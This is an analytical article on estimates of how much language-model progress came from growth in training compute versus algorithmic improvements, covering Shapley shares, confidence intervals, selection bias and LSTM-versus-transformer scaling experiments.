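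The range of 60% to 95% is therefore the spread of 12 estimates, each for a different comparison. It is not a confidence interval, so it does not mean that compute's true share probably lies within it. Ho and colleagues calculated all the shares from one set of coefficients and give no margins of error. The NeurIPS version describes the shares as for "illustrative purposes only".

### The twelve pairs

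The oldest of the six models is a recurrent network (RNN) from 2012, followed by an LSTM from 2016. The transformer is a 2018 model by Baevski and Auli, the earliest in the data with the decoder-only design of the GPT models. The other three are OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher. The table gives algorithms' share of the improvement in each pair, from the NeurIPS version, with compute accounting for the rest.

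| Earlier model | to LSTM (2016) | to transformer (2018) | to GPT-2 (2019) | to GPT-3 (2020) | to Gopher (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | 44% | 32% | 33% | 24% | 22% |
| LSTM (2016) | – | 18% | 12% | 10% | 14% |
| Transformer (2018) | – | – | 5% | 7% | 13% |

Compute's share is more than half in every pair of models and more than two-thirds in all but one. It is 86% or higher in half of the pairs. It is 79% in the pair that covers the longest period, from the RNN to Gopher.

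The 12 pairs share models, so they are not independent measurements. Each of the three oldest models appears in five pairs, and a mistake in its recorded size or date would affect all five. The paper also leaves out the three pairs among GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher, which would have shown the most recent progress separately.

"Compute" in these figures is the sum of two Shapley shares, one for larger models and one for larger training sets. The next table lists them separately for six of the pairs, along with algorithms' share from the March 2024 version.

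| Pair | Larger models | More data | Algorithms | Algorithms, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN to LSTM | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| RNN to GPT-2 | 47.7% | 20.1% | 32.9% | 24.6% |
| RNN to GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| LSTM to transformer | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| LSTM to GPT-3 | 69.9% | 20.0% | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| Transformer to GPT-2 | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% | 4.9% |

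Counting all of the data share as compute is not quite accurate, because the equation leaves out repeated passes over the same text. Developers often trained early models for many epochs on small benchmarks, so moving to larger datasets did not always require a matching increase in compute. This matters most for the RNN and the LSTM, where more data accounts for 40 of the 57 percentage points that Ho and colleagues attribute to compute scaling.

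The rounded figures of 60–95% and 5–40% fit the March table, in which compute's share is 59–95% and algorithms' share is 5–41%. The ranges in the NeurIPS table are 57–95% and 5–44%, but the revised paper kept the original rounded figures. The March table also had a column for better use of parameters, which accounted for 1–5% of the improvement. Ho and colleagues dropped this column from the NeurIPS table because its values were almost always zero.

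Without that column, most of the rows add up to slightly more than 100%, with a maximum of 101.1%. The paper attributes this to rounding, but rounding three numbers to one decimal place can change their sum by at most 0.15 percentage points. More likely, the missing share is slightly negative, because the revised coefficients imply that models got very slightly worse at using parameters.

The NeurIPS estimate for GPT-2 does not fit with the others. GPT-2 came out soon after the transformer and was trained at a larger scale, so algorithms should account for less of the improvement from the RNN to GPT-2 than from the RNN to the transformer. Their share falls from 33% to 25% in the March version, but rises from 32% to 33% in the NeurIPS version. The paper does not explain the rise, and the NeurIPS value for GPT-2 may be an error. The two versions also differ most on this estimate, by eight points.

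### Why the choice of models matters

The equation uses a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so the gain it attributes to algorithms between two models depends mainly on how far apart they were published. The gain it attributes to compute depends on how much larger the later model and its training set are. The equation therefore attributes most of the gain to compute when the models were published close together but differ greatly in size, and to algorithms when they are similar in size but many years apart.

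An invented example shows how large this effect is. Suppose the first model has the smallest size and the smallest training set in the data. With the NeurIPS coefficients for WikiText-103, its loss is about 2.47 + 2.21 = 4.67. The first number comes from its limited size and the second from its limited data. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the first number by 10^−0.083, or 0.83. One year of better algorithms multiplies the second by e^−0.038, or 0.96. The table gives the Shapley shares of the fall in perplexity for four possible successors, all with training sets of the same size. It leaves out the tiny yearly change in the use of parameters.

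| Years between the models | Growth in parameters | Compute's share | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | 10-fold | 58% | 42% |
| 4 | 1,000-fold | 76% | 24% |
| 8 | 2-fold | 20% | 80% |

The rate of algorithmic progress is the same in all four rows, yet algorithms' share varies from 16% to 80%. The published range of 5–44% is narrower because every pair of models that Ho and colleagues chose involved a large increase in model size, training data or both. If they had included two models of similar scale published several years apart, compute's lowest share could have been far below 60%.

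The upper limit of 95% comes from comparing Baevski and Auli's transformer, published in September 2018, with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The equation assumes that algorithms improve at a constant yearly rate, so it attributes little progress to them over those five months, while models and training sets grew considerably. The 95% share for compute therefore reflects one large step in scale and is weak evidence of how much compute contributed over a decade.

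Timing also explains the difference between GPT-3 and Gopher. The paper dates both to 2021, but GPT-3 came out in May 2020 and Gopher in December 2021. GPT-3 came 20 months after the 2018 transformer and Gopher 39 months after it, and algorithms' share is 7% for GPT-3 and 13% for Gopher.

Because the main equation represents algorithmic progress only by date, the shares also don't reflect the algorithms each model actually used. The equation has no term for whether a model is a transformer. It attributes 18% of the improvement from the LSTM to the 2018 transformer to algorithms, and it would have given the same share if the 2018 model had been another LSTM of the same size. In his 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho wrote that he had implicitly assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, and called this "clearly false". Comparing two individual models can therefore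 be misleading even if the equation describes the average trend well.

### Why these shares are higher than the log share

For the pair of models with the longest interval between them, compute's share of the progress is 79%, well above its log share of 56–62%. The periods behind the two estimates differ by two years, and compute may not have grown between two particular models as it did in general. These differences could explain part of the gap, but the two methods can also disagree strongly about the same pair of models.

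In the second row of the invented example, training compute grows tenfold over four years. The NeurIPS coefficients imply that algorithms increase effective compute about 150-fold in that time, so compute's log share is 31%. Its Shapley share is 58%.

The two shares differ because, in the fitted equation, adding parameters reduces the loss more than adding data does. Doubling the parameters lowers the parameter term of the loss by 5.6%, whereas doubling the training data lowers the data term by only 2.1%. Nearly all the algorithmic progress in this equation takes the form of more effective data. The log share counts each doubling of effective data as a full doubling of effective compute, although it reduces the loss much less than doubling the parameters does. Under a scaling law that depends only on total compute, like the one by Kaplan and colleagues, this difference does not arise and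 the two shares nearly agree.

The Shapley shares avoid this conversion because they divide the predicted fall in perplexity directly, so they are less sensitive to some of the changes that affected the halving time. Correcting the data shortened the preferred halving time by more than a quarter, but in 10 of the 12 pairs it changed algorithms' share by no more than three percentage points. The corrections mainly affected the shares by moving some of the credit for scaling from larger datasets to larger models.

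The shares could be wrong even though they are stable. Ho and colleagues note that larger scale and better algorithms often arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If the equation attributes to model size some of the improvement that came from a new design, the shares will be wrong in both versions.

### Did the share of algorithms fall?

Ho and colleagues found that algorithms' share of progress has shrunk over time, at least among models close to the best of their day. Erdil and Besiroglu found the same pattern for image classifiers. Among the language models, algorithms account for 44% of the improvement from 2012 to 2016, 18% from 2016 to 2018, and 5% from the 2018 transformer to GPT-2.

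After GPT-2, however, the algorithmic share rises. Algorithms account for 5% of the improvement from the transformer to GPT-2 but 13% from the transformer to Gopher, so their share between GPT-2 and Gopher must have been higher than 13%. Starting from the LSTM, the share also rises slightly, from 12% for GPT-2 to 14% for Gopher.

The size of the decline depends on which later model is used. If the comparison ends with GPT-2, algorithms' share is 33% when it starts with the RNN, 12% when it starts with the LSTM and 5% when it starts with the transformer. If it ends with Gopher, the shares are 22%, 14% and 13%. Most of the decline with Gopher is between the RNN and the 2016 LSTM, and starting with the 2018 transformer instead of the LSTM lowers the share by only about one percentage point.

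A temporary surge in compute would produce this pattern, because algorithms' share would fall during the surge and recover afterwards. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI links the decline to faster compute scaling from around 2018, when physical compute jumps in the paper's graph.

### Testing for a change in the rate

The equation uses a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so we can't tell from the shares whether that progress sped up or slowed down. If progress had slowed after 2018, the equation would have averaged the fast and slow years together. Its shares for algorithms would be too low for the early pairs and too high for the later ones, and the algorithms' share would have declined more steeply than the published figures show.

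Ho and colleagues also compared halving times before and after each cutoff year from 2016 to 2020, and found a pronounced difference only for 2017. Researchers introduced the transformer that year, so faster progress afterwards is plausible. But a lasting change at the start of 2017 should also have produced a noticeable difference with a cutoff of 2016 or 2018, since moving the cutoff by a year leaves most models in the same group. The data also contain few models from before 2017, which makes the earlier rate uncertain. With only one clear difference among five tested years, the result could easily be due to chance or to a handful of early models.

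Ho and colleagues caution that the test could miss a moderate speed-up, and it could equally miss a moderate slowdown. The test is evidence against a very large fall in the rate of algorithmic progress after 2018, but it cannot rule out a smaller one.

### Three explanations for the decline

Ho and colleagues consider three reasons why algorithms might have become relatively less important:

- Developers increased training compute faster than algorithms improved.
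- The transformer was an exceptional innovation, and later ones mattered less.
- Algorithmic innovation slowed down in general.

Of the three explanations, they favour faster growth in compute. This fits developers' emphasis on scaling after GPT-2 appeared in 2019, and compute grew faster between the later models in their table than between the earlier ones. If either of the other two explanations were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed after the transformer's release, but the estimated rate increased slightly with a cutoff of 2018.

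In support, the paper reports that compute grew by an average of 9% a year between the transformer and GPT-3, compared with 2% between the RNN and GPT-2. Read literally, both figures are far below the 300% a year implied by the doubling every six months that the same paper reports. They may refer to growth in the logarithm of compute. For example, an increase from 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP multiplies compute by 10,000 but raises the exponent by only 21%. If so, the comparison would still support faster scaling in the later period, but the percentages would not be ordinary growth rates.

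The equation holds the rate of algorithmic progress constant, so faster growth in scale is almost the only possible explanation for the decline in the published shares. The decline therefore doesn't help show which of the three explanations of what really happened is correct. The evidence for that comes from the data about compute and from the cutoff test.

The test provides weaker evidence against the transformer explanation than Ho and colleagues suggest. Researchers adopted the transformer gradually. More than half of the models in the data are not transformers, and since few models date from before 2017, many of the others must have come out after the transformer was introduced. As transformers replaced older designs, the average model would have improved even if nobody had made another important discovery. The equation would count that gradual switch as continuing algorithmic progress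 after 2018. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also supports the transformer explanation, attributing most of the efficiency gain it measures to the move from LSTMs to transformers and to the later rebalancing of model size and training data.

Faster scaling and the transformer also overlap as explanations. Ho and colleagues point out that the transformer may have given developers a convenient way to use more compute productively. If so, some of the gains from scaling after 2018 depended on an algorithmic innovation from 2017. The pairwise shares count all the improvement from those larger models as a contribution of compute.

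## Confidence intervals and bias

Every estimate of how much language model progress came from compute and how much from algorithms depends on how fast algorithms improved, and Ho and colleagues could estimate that rate only roughly. Their confidence intervals allow for random variation in the data and, in one case, for different equations giving different results. They do not allow for bias, an error in one direction that would remain even with data on many more models of the same kind.

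### How the interval changed

The table gives the halving times from both versions of the paper, in months.

| Version | Estimate | Median | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Preferred equation | 8.4 | – | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| March 2024 | Several equations combined | 7.8 | – | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | Preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | Several equations combined | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

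Ho and colleagues gave an interval of around 5 to 14 months in the March abstract and around 2 to 22 months in the NeurIPS abstract. Much of this widening comes from their switch from reporting the preferred equation's interval to reporting the combined estimate's. The combined estimate's 95% interval widened less, from 1.5–17.6 months to 0.9–24.6 months.

Ho and colleagues attribute the wider interval to their corrections to the data and their new way of combining equations. The combining method cannot explain why the preferred equation's interval also widened, because that estimate uses only one equation. The corrected data probably explain most of that widening, and chance probably contributed, since they used only 100 resamples. They give the lower end of the preferred equation's interval as 2.4 months in a footnote and 2.6 months in a table.

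The main text of the NeurIPS version gives 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval, but the abstract and an appendix give it as a 90% interval. The 90% label is almost certainly correct, because a footnote comparing the new results with the March 95% intervals gives a wider range of 0.9 to 24.6 months. The confusion seems to have spread to a 2026 Epoch AI table, which lists the study's result as a threefold gain in efficiency each year, with a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Those limits correspond to halving times of about 21 months and 2 months, close to the 90% interval.

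### Why the estimate is so uncertain

Much of the uncertainty arises because scale increased with publication date. Suppose, as an invented example, that training sets grow fourfold each year, that every developer follows this trend exactly, and that the natural logarithm of the loss falls by 0.05 a year. Exponents for data of 0.03 and 0.01 would then fit every observation equally well but imply very different halving times. With an exponent of 0.03, larger training sets account for 0.042 of the yearly fall and algorithms for 0.008, which gives a halving time of about 30 months. With an exponent of 0.01, larger training sets account for 0.014 and algorithms for 0.036, which gives a halving time of 2.3 months.

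The correct exponent can be identified only from models that are unusually large or small for their date. The real data include such models, but few from before 2017, so they provide little evidence about the effect of scale in the early years.

The halving time is especially sensitive to β_data, the exponent for data, because the formula divides by it. The 90% interval for β_data is 0.020 to 0.050. With the other NeurIPS coefficients unchanged, those two values give halving times of 4.4 and 11.1 months, a range that covers most of the preferred equation's 90% interval.

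The trade-off between the two yearly coefficients, α_year and β_year, adds to the problem. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level, but their combined effect is steadier, with Ho and colleagues finding a positive sum in 94.9% of 1,000 resamples, compared with 95.2% in the March version.

The sum α_year + β_year is an imperfect test of whether algorithms improved. The rate of progress is α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data, and β_data is much smaller than α_param, so a change in β_year affects the rate more than an equal change in α_year. For example, if α_year were −0.04 and β_year were 0.02, the sum would be negative, but effective compute would still grow by about 20% a year. The preferred equation's 95% interval contains only positive halving times, so fewer of its resamples imply worsening algorithms than the 5.1% that fail the sum test.

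The equations disagree, which adds to the uncertainty. On a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the equations combined is about twice as wide as the interval for the preferred equation alone. Cross-validation does little to narrow it, because most of the equations predict about equally well. For example, model 1 has an average squared error of 0.0476, compared with 0.0468 for the preferred equation, even though it uses the same constants for three benchmarks whose perplexities are not comparable.

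### What this means for compute's share

If physical compute doubled every six months, compute's log share is H / (H + 6), where H is the halving time in months. The next table applies this formula to four of the NeurIPS estimates. The shares and nine-year gains are calculated from the published halving times and are not the paper's own results.

| Halving time | Where it comes from | Gain from algorithms over nine years | Compute's log share |
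|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | Lower end of the combined 90% interval | 10¹⁹-fold | 22% |
| 6.1 months | Preferred equation | 210,000-fold | 50% |
| 7.5 months | Combined estimate | 22,000-fold | 56% |
| 22.5 months | Upper end of the combined 90% interval | 28-fold | 79% |

The 95% interval for the halving time, 0.9 to 24.6 months, would widen the range for compute's share to 13–80%. Uncertainty about the growth of compute matters less. Sevilla and colleagues gave an interval of 4.3 to 9.0 months for its doubling time. If the halving time is 7.5 months, compute's share varies only from 64% to 45% across that interval.

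Compute accounts for more than half of the growth in effective compute only if it doubles in less time than algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for a given level of performance. With a doubling time of 6 months and the preferred equation's median halving time of 6.1 months, the two contributions are almost equal. The claim that compute contributed more therefore depends on using the combined estimate, a faster rate of compute growth or the Shapley shares.

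However, the fastest rates in these intervals are not believable over nine years. With a halving time of 1.7 months, a developer in 2023 could have trained a model to match Seq2Seq, the 2014 translation model, with about four arithmetic operations. Even with a halving time of 3.3 months, the lower end of the preferred equation's 90% interval, the developer would have needed only about 8 billion operations, enough to train a model with 1,000 parameters on 1.3 million tokens. Ho and colleagues are also sceptical of the very short halving times and say they report them for transparency. Ruling out these halving times makes it unlikely that compute's share was very low, but does not lower the upper end of the range for that share.

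The better-known range of 60–95% for the Shapley shares includes none of this uncertainty. In the invented comparison of two models published four years apart, where the later one had ten times as many parameters, compute's Shapley share was 58%. The 90% interval for β_year is 0.017 to 0.082. In a rough calculation that leaves the other coefficients unchanged, compute's share is 75% at the low end of that interval and 41% at the high end. These are not proper confidence limits, because the coefficients tend to move together, but they show that the uncertainty within one pair of models can be as large as the differences between pairs.

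### If some developers have better algorithms

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill questions the assumption in Ho and colleagues' equation that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill points out that if this were true, Anthropic could not have had better algorithms than xAI in 2025, and xAI could not have had better ones than university researchers.

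There is good evidence that developers differ. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes 14–18% of the differences in language models' performance to company-specific effects. Its data cover 2022 to 2025, mostly later than the models Ho and colleagues studied, but there is little reason to think developers were equal before then.

If these differences were unrelated to scale, they would only add noise. Whitfill argues that they probably are related, because developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work, for example in small experiments. This would create a selection bias in the data, because the models with the most compute would not use a random sample of the algorithms available at the time.

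To show the effect, Whitfill simplifies the scaling law by leaving out the irreducible loss and the term for model size. The logarithm of the loss is then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε.

D is the amount of training data, Y is the date, and ε measures how much better a developer's algorithms are than the average for that date. Researchers cannot observe ε, so the equation they fit leaves out the last term. If developers with more data also have better algorithms, both lower their models' loss, but the fitted equation attributes the whole reduction to data.

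Let k be the average difference in ε that accompanies a difference of 1 in ln D among models of the same date, and let g be the yearly growth in ln D. In a large sample, Whitfill's proof implies that the fitted coefficients approach

fitted β = β(1 + k)

fitted β_year = β_year − βgk.

The true rate of algorithmic progress is r = β_year/β. Dividing the fitted coefficients gives

estimated rate = (r − gk) / (1 + k).

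If k is positive, the estimated rate is too low. The fitted exponent is too large, so each year of better algorithms appears equivalent to less extra data. The large exponent also overstates the improvement from growth in data over time, which leaves too little for algorithms to explain. If k is negative, both errors reverse and algorithms appear to improve too fast. Whitfill's result requires that datasets grew, that more data helped, that algorithms improved and that k is greater than −1.

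The true log share of scale is g/(r + g), and the formula implies that the estimated share is 1 + k times as large. In the next table, training data and algorithmic efficiency both actually double every year, so the true halving time is 12 months and the true share of scale is 50%.

| Data efficiency of a developer with ten times as much data | k | Estimated halving time | Estimated share of scale |
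|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times as high | 0.25 | 20 months | 62.5% |
| The same | 0 | 12 months | 50% |
| 0.56 times as high | −0.25 | 7.2 months | 37.5% |

Whitfill does not know whether the link between dataset size and algorithm quality is positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also employ the best researchers, since building a large dataset and improving algorithms both take technical skill. That would make k positive, and the published estimates would understate the contribution of algorithms. But a company with better algorithms may need less data. If Anthropic could beat xAI's best model using a modest dataset and cared only about having the leading model, it would have no reason to collect more. In that case k would be negative and the estimates would overstate the contribution of algorithms.

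### How large the bias could be

Whitfill simulated the problem using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study, but with invented losses. The true growth rate of data efficiency in the simulations was 0.45 a year, a halving time of 18.5 months. Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations at each of several correlations between algorithm quality and the logarithm of dataset size. The estimated rate was 0.165 (a halving time of about 50 months) when the correlation was 0.5, and 0.93 (about 9 months) when it was −0.5.

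A moderate negative correlation could make slow progress look about as fast as Ho and colleagues' March estimate. The result depends on how much algorithms differ between developers. Whitfill had to assume that figure, so the simulation shows only that the bias could be large.

Whitfill's note compares two estimates of the exponent β, which is about 0.37 in experiments that keep algorithms fixed and about 0.04 in the March version of Ho and colleagues' study. The rate of progress is β_year/β, so Whitfill suggests as a first estimate that the study may overstate this rate by a factor of about nine, but adds that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

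This factor is a poor correction because it assumes that only β is wrong, while Whitfill's proof shows that selection also distorts β_year. Correcting both coefficients with Whitfill's formulas gives a true β_year of about 0.036 − 0.33g, which is negative if training sets grew by more than about 12% a year, as they almost certainly did. A negative β_year means that algorithms got worse, so selection could explain the entire gap between the exponents only if that had happened.

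The exponents also describe different things, since the experimental value of 0.37 applies only to the part of the loss caused by limited data, while the exponent in Whitfill's simplified equation applies to the whole loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, 1% more data lowers the total loss by 0.18% for a model with 100 million parameters and 100 million tokens, by 0.06% for one with a billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, and by only 0.014% for Chinchilla. The March coefficients of Ho and colleagues imply a reduction of about 0.02%, so the gap is ninefold for the small model and absent for Chinchilla. Errors in the recorded sizes of models and datasets could cause some of the remaining gap, because they also make scale appear less useful.

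A rate nine times slower would also conflict with direct measurements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* says Whitfill's correction could reduce estimated progress "by about an order of magnitude". That reduction applies to the growth rate, so the total gain would shrink by much more. A 22,000-fold gain over nine years would become about threefold, and compute's log share would rise from 56% to 92%. Yet the 61-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found for translation took only three years. One task can improve faster than others, but a threefold gain across all of language modelling would be surprisingly small for a period that included the invention of the transformer.

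Comparing models of different sizes from the same paper largely avoids selection bias, because those models usually share their algorithms. When Ho and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same paper, which gives such comparisons more weight, the halving time fell to 4.5 months. If selection bias had caused a large overstatement of algorithmic progress, the halving time should have risen. This is only weak evidence against such an overstatement, because the 4.5-month estimate is very uncertain.

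### Responses to the criticism

In a 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho rejected the assumption of equal algorithms and wrote that growth rates might be up to nine times slower than his paper had estimated. He called Whitfill's argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a minor bug in the study's code, but the selection problem is more serious because fixing the code would not remove it.

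Ho still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, partly because different methods of estimating it give similar results. But Whitfill argues that the same problem affects almost every estimate based on published models, so several methods could agree because they share the same bias. In the equation that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to image classifiers, algorithmic progress also depends only on the date.

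Ho's other evidence includes a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the newer gpt-oss-20b. Both used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. Converting the improvement into a yearly rate requires knowing how much extra compute would have helped, which Epoch AI inferred from other GPT models. If the larger of those models also had better algorithms, Epoch AI attributed too much of their improvement to compute and underestimated algorithmic progress. The comparison could also overstate general progress if OpenAI prepared gpt-oss-20b especially well for tests like MMLU.

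Collecting more published results would narrow the confidence intervals but leave the selection bias in place. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Another option is to find an outside event that changed developers' compute without affecting the quality of their algorithms. An unexpected chip shortage that affected only some developers might qualify. In a post about whether AI systems could rapidly speed up AI research, Ho and Whitfill also conclude that experiments are the best way to get better evidence.

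## Algorithmic gains that depend on the scale of compute

Experiments avoid the selection bias in published results because the researchers decide how much compute each algorithm gets. They have also shown that some algorithms save a larger proportion of compute in large training runs than in small ones. When this happens, no single percentage describes how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms.

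### Parallel curves and steeper curves

Suppose a graph plots a model's test score against its training compute, with each step along the horizontal axis a tenfold increase in compute. In this invented example, a developer increases compute 10,000-fold and also replaces an old algorithm with a new one. The table gives the scores for two possible new algorithms.

| Training compute | Old algorithm | New algorithm, parallel curve | New algorithm, steeper curve |
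|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| 10,000 times as much | 60 | 65 | 75 |

With the old algorithm, each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points. Switching to the parallel algorithm also adds 5 points, at every level of compute. Compute therefore accounts for 20 points of the total 25-point gain and the algorithm for 5, regardless of which changes first.

The steeper algorithm also adds 5 points at the starting level, but it gains 7.5 points from each tenfold increase in compute. The total gain is 35 points. Compute alone would have raised the score by 20 points and the algorithm alone by 5, so the other 10 points appear only when the developer changes both. The algorithm's share of the progress is 43% if those 10 points are credited to it and 14% if they are credited to compute. The Shapley method splits them equally, which gives the algorithm 29%. The equal split is a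 convention and doesn't show that either input produced half of the joint gain.

The algorithm's compute-equivalent gain also grows. To match the new algorithm, the old one would need 10 times as much compute at the starting level and 1,000 times as much at the higher level.

The same thing happens with scaling laws. Let R be the reducible loss, the part of a model's loss above the irreducible minimum. If the old algorithm follows R = aC^−p and the new one R = bC^−q, the old algorithm needs G times as much compute to match the new one at compute C, where

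G = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1).

If the exponents p and q are equal, the saving is the same at every scale of compute, C. If q is larger than p, the saving grows without limit as C grows, even if nobody invents anything else.

### Removing innovations one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. Its researchers began with ablations, experiments in which they replaced one modern component of a small transformer with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

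| Change from older to newer method | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalising a layer's inputs instead of its outputs | 1.87-fold |
| Simplifying the normalisation (layernorm to RMSNorm) | 1.09-fold |
| Replacing the optimiser SGD with AdamW | 1.67-fold |
| Changing how the learning rate falls during training | Less than 1.05-fold |

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, and an optimiser is the rule for adjusting the network's parameters during training. Every innovation tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of four, and most reduced it by much less.

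The researchers also compared three complete designs: an LSTM, a "Modern Transformer" with all the recent components, and a "Retro Transformer" with four of them reverted to older versions. The four were the normalisation, the activation function, the method of encoding word positions and the learning-rate schedule. At a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Modern Transformer needed 6.28 times less compute than the LSTM, and the Retro Transformer 4.69 times less. These figures imply that the four later changes together reduced compute only 1.3-fold. Comparing individual training curves gives a 2.7-fold reduction, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

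For some innovations that were too difficult to test at this scale, the researchers took rough estimates from other studies: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 6.28 gives a total of 60-fold, about 365 times less than 22,000.

The tiny models may understate the advantage of better designs. The smallest models store 32 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in their vocabulary, and these 1.6 million parameters are almost the entire model. In the largest transformer, the vocabulary takes up about 12.9 million of the 29 million parameters. Improving a network's other layers may not save much compute when they are such a small part of it.

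### Scaling runs with LSTMs and transformers

To test whether the savings grow with scale, the researchers trained each design at eight sizes. The transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 11.2 million. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter from C4, a large collection of web text. This was twice the Chinchilla ratio, so that every run would reach the most efficient point on its curve. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each of the three designs, with the same amount of tuning for each.

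The largest transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest LSTM about 3 × 10¹⁶, by the formula C ≈ 6ND. The researchers subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at 10¹⁶ FLOP and above.

The LSTM's curve was flatter than the transformer's. The LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The curves of the Modern and Retro Transformers had almost the same slope, as did those of transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW. The components invented after 2017 therefore seem to save a similar proportion of compute at every scale tested, while the transformer saves a larger proportion as compute grows. The researchers ran this test on the later components as a group, so small changes in slope from individual components could have cancelled out.

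The transformer's fitted exponent was 0.094, within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found with the same tokenizer and slightly different data. The LSTM's exponent had no comparable check, because few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale.

### Extending the curves to 2023

The researchers then extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the frontier of compute in 2023. They multiplied the savings from three sources. The first is the change from an LSTM to a transformer with model size and data balanced as Kaplan and colleagues advised. The second is the change to the better balance that Hoffmann and colleagues found with Chinchilla. The third is innovations that have the same benefit at every scale. The table's log shares for 2023 are calculated from these savings.

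| Source of the gain | 2023 compute | Log share | 2025 compute | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 725-fold | 74% | 846-fold | 68% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 15% | Nearly 10-fold | 23% |
| Other innovations | 2.6-fold | 11% | About 2.5-fold | 9% |
| Total | 6,930-fold | 100% | 21,400-fold | 100% |

These figures come from the paper's first version, from November 2025. A revised version lowers the transformer's contribution at 2023 compute to 352-fold, or 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Adding the Chinchilla rebalancing raises the share to 88%. The often-quoted 91% is the first version's figure for the same two changes at 2025 compute. The revised percentages imply a total gain of about 3,400-fold, half the earlier total, but the transformer's share hardly changes because it is calculated from logarithms.

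Even the original total is smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 3.2. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations could account for the rest. But they describe the 22,000-fold gain as covering 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023. The researchers also compare Ho and colleagues' yearly gain of 2.83-fold with their own estimate of 2.23-fold. Compounded over 11 years, these differ by a factor of about 14.

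If most of the measured efficiency comes from the transformer's steeper curve, developers could have kept gaining efficiency just by adding compute to a design from 2017. In an equation that represents algorithms only by date, those gains can appear as a steady yearly rate of progress and be mistaken for a steady stream of discoveries. The researchers suggest that compute, rather than time, may explain most algorithmic progress.

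Developers with small compute budgets would have gained much less. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the researchers estimate that all the innovations together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved 32-fold in ten years, more than algorithms did at this scale.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The 2023 compute level, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, is about 65,000 times that of the largest transformer run and more than 400,000 times that of the largest LSTM run. Extrapolating that far makes small errors in slope large. The researchers estimate that the gap between transformers and LSTMs grows by 63% a year when compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the gap would widen 44-fold between the largest transformer run and the 2023 level. If it widened 2.0-fold or 2.4-fold for each tenfold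 increase, the total would be 28-fold or 67-fold.

The measured slopes could be wrong, partly because the researchers made the transformers both wider and deeper as they scaled them up but kept the LSTM at one layer. They had some grounds for this, since a one-layer LSTM beat a two-layer one at the smallest and largest sizes they tried, and earlier work suggested that the best number of layers rises only slowly with size. At much larger scales, though, a one-layer LSTM would probably be a poor choice, and its curve would look too flat.

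Training settings can matter as much as design. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. A recent study used better settings to nearly close the gap between SGD and Adam for training transformers, though researchers had long believed SGD was much worse. According to the paper, similar "golden" settings might exist for LSTMs and could change even the slope of their curve. Developers have spent years tuning large transformers but have had little reason to tune LSTMs.

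Short texts may have affected the comparison in both directions. The models processed 128 tokens at a time, so transformers could benefit little from their ability to use distant words. The LSTM learned from errors traced back over only 32 tokens, which may have made it worse at using earlier text.

The size of the gain also depends on the choice of frontier. The paper's 2023 level, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, lies on a trend for notable AI models and is far below the largest training runs of the time. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1,600 times as much. At the slope implied by the paper, the transformer's advantage would be about 12 times larger at GPT-4's scale than at the paper's 2023 level. No experiment has tested an LSTM near either scale.

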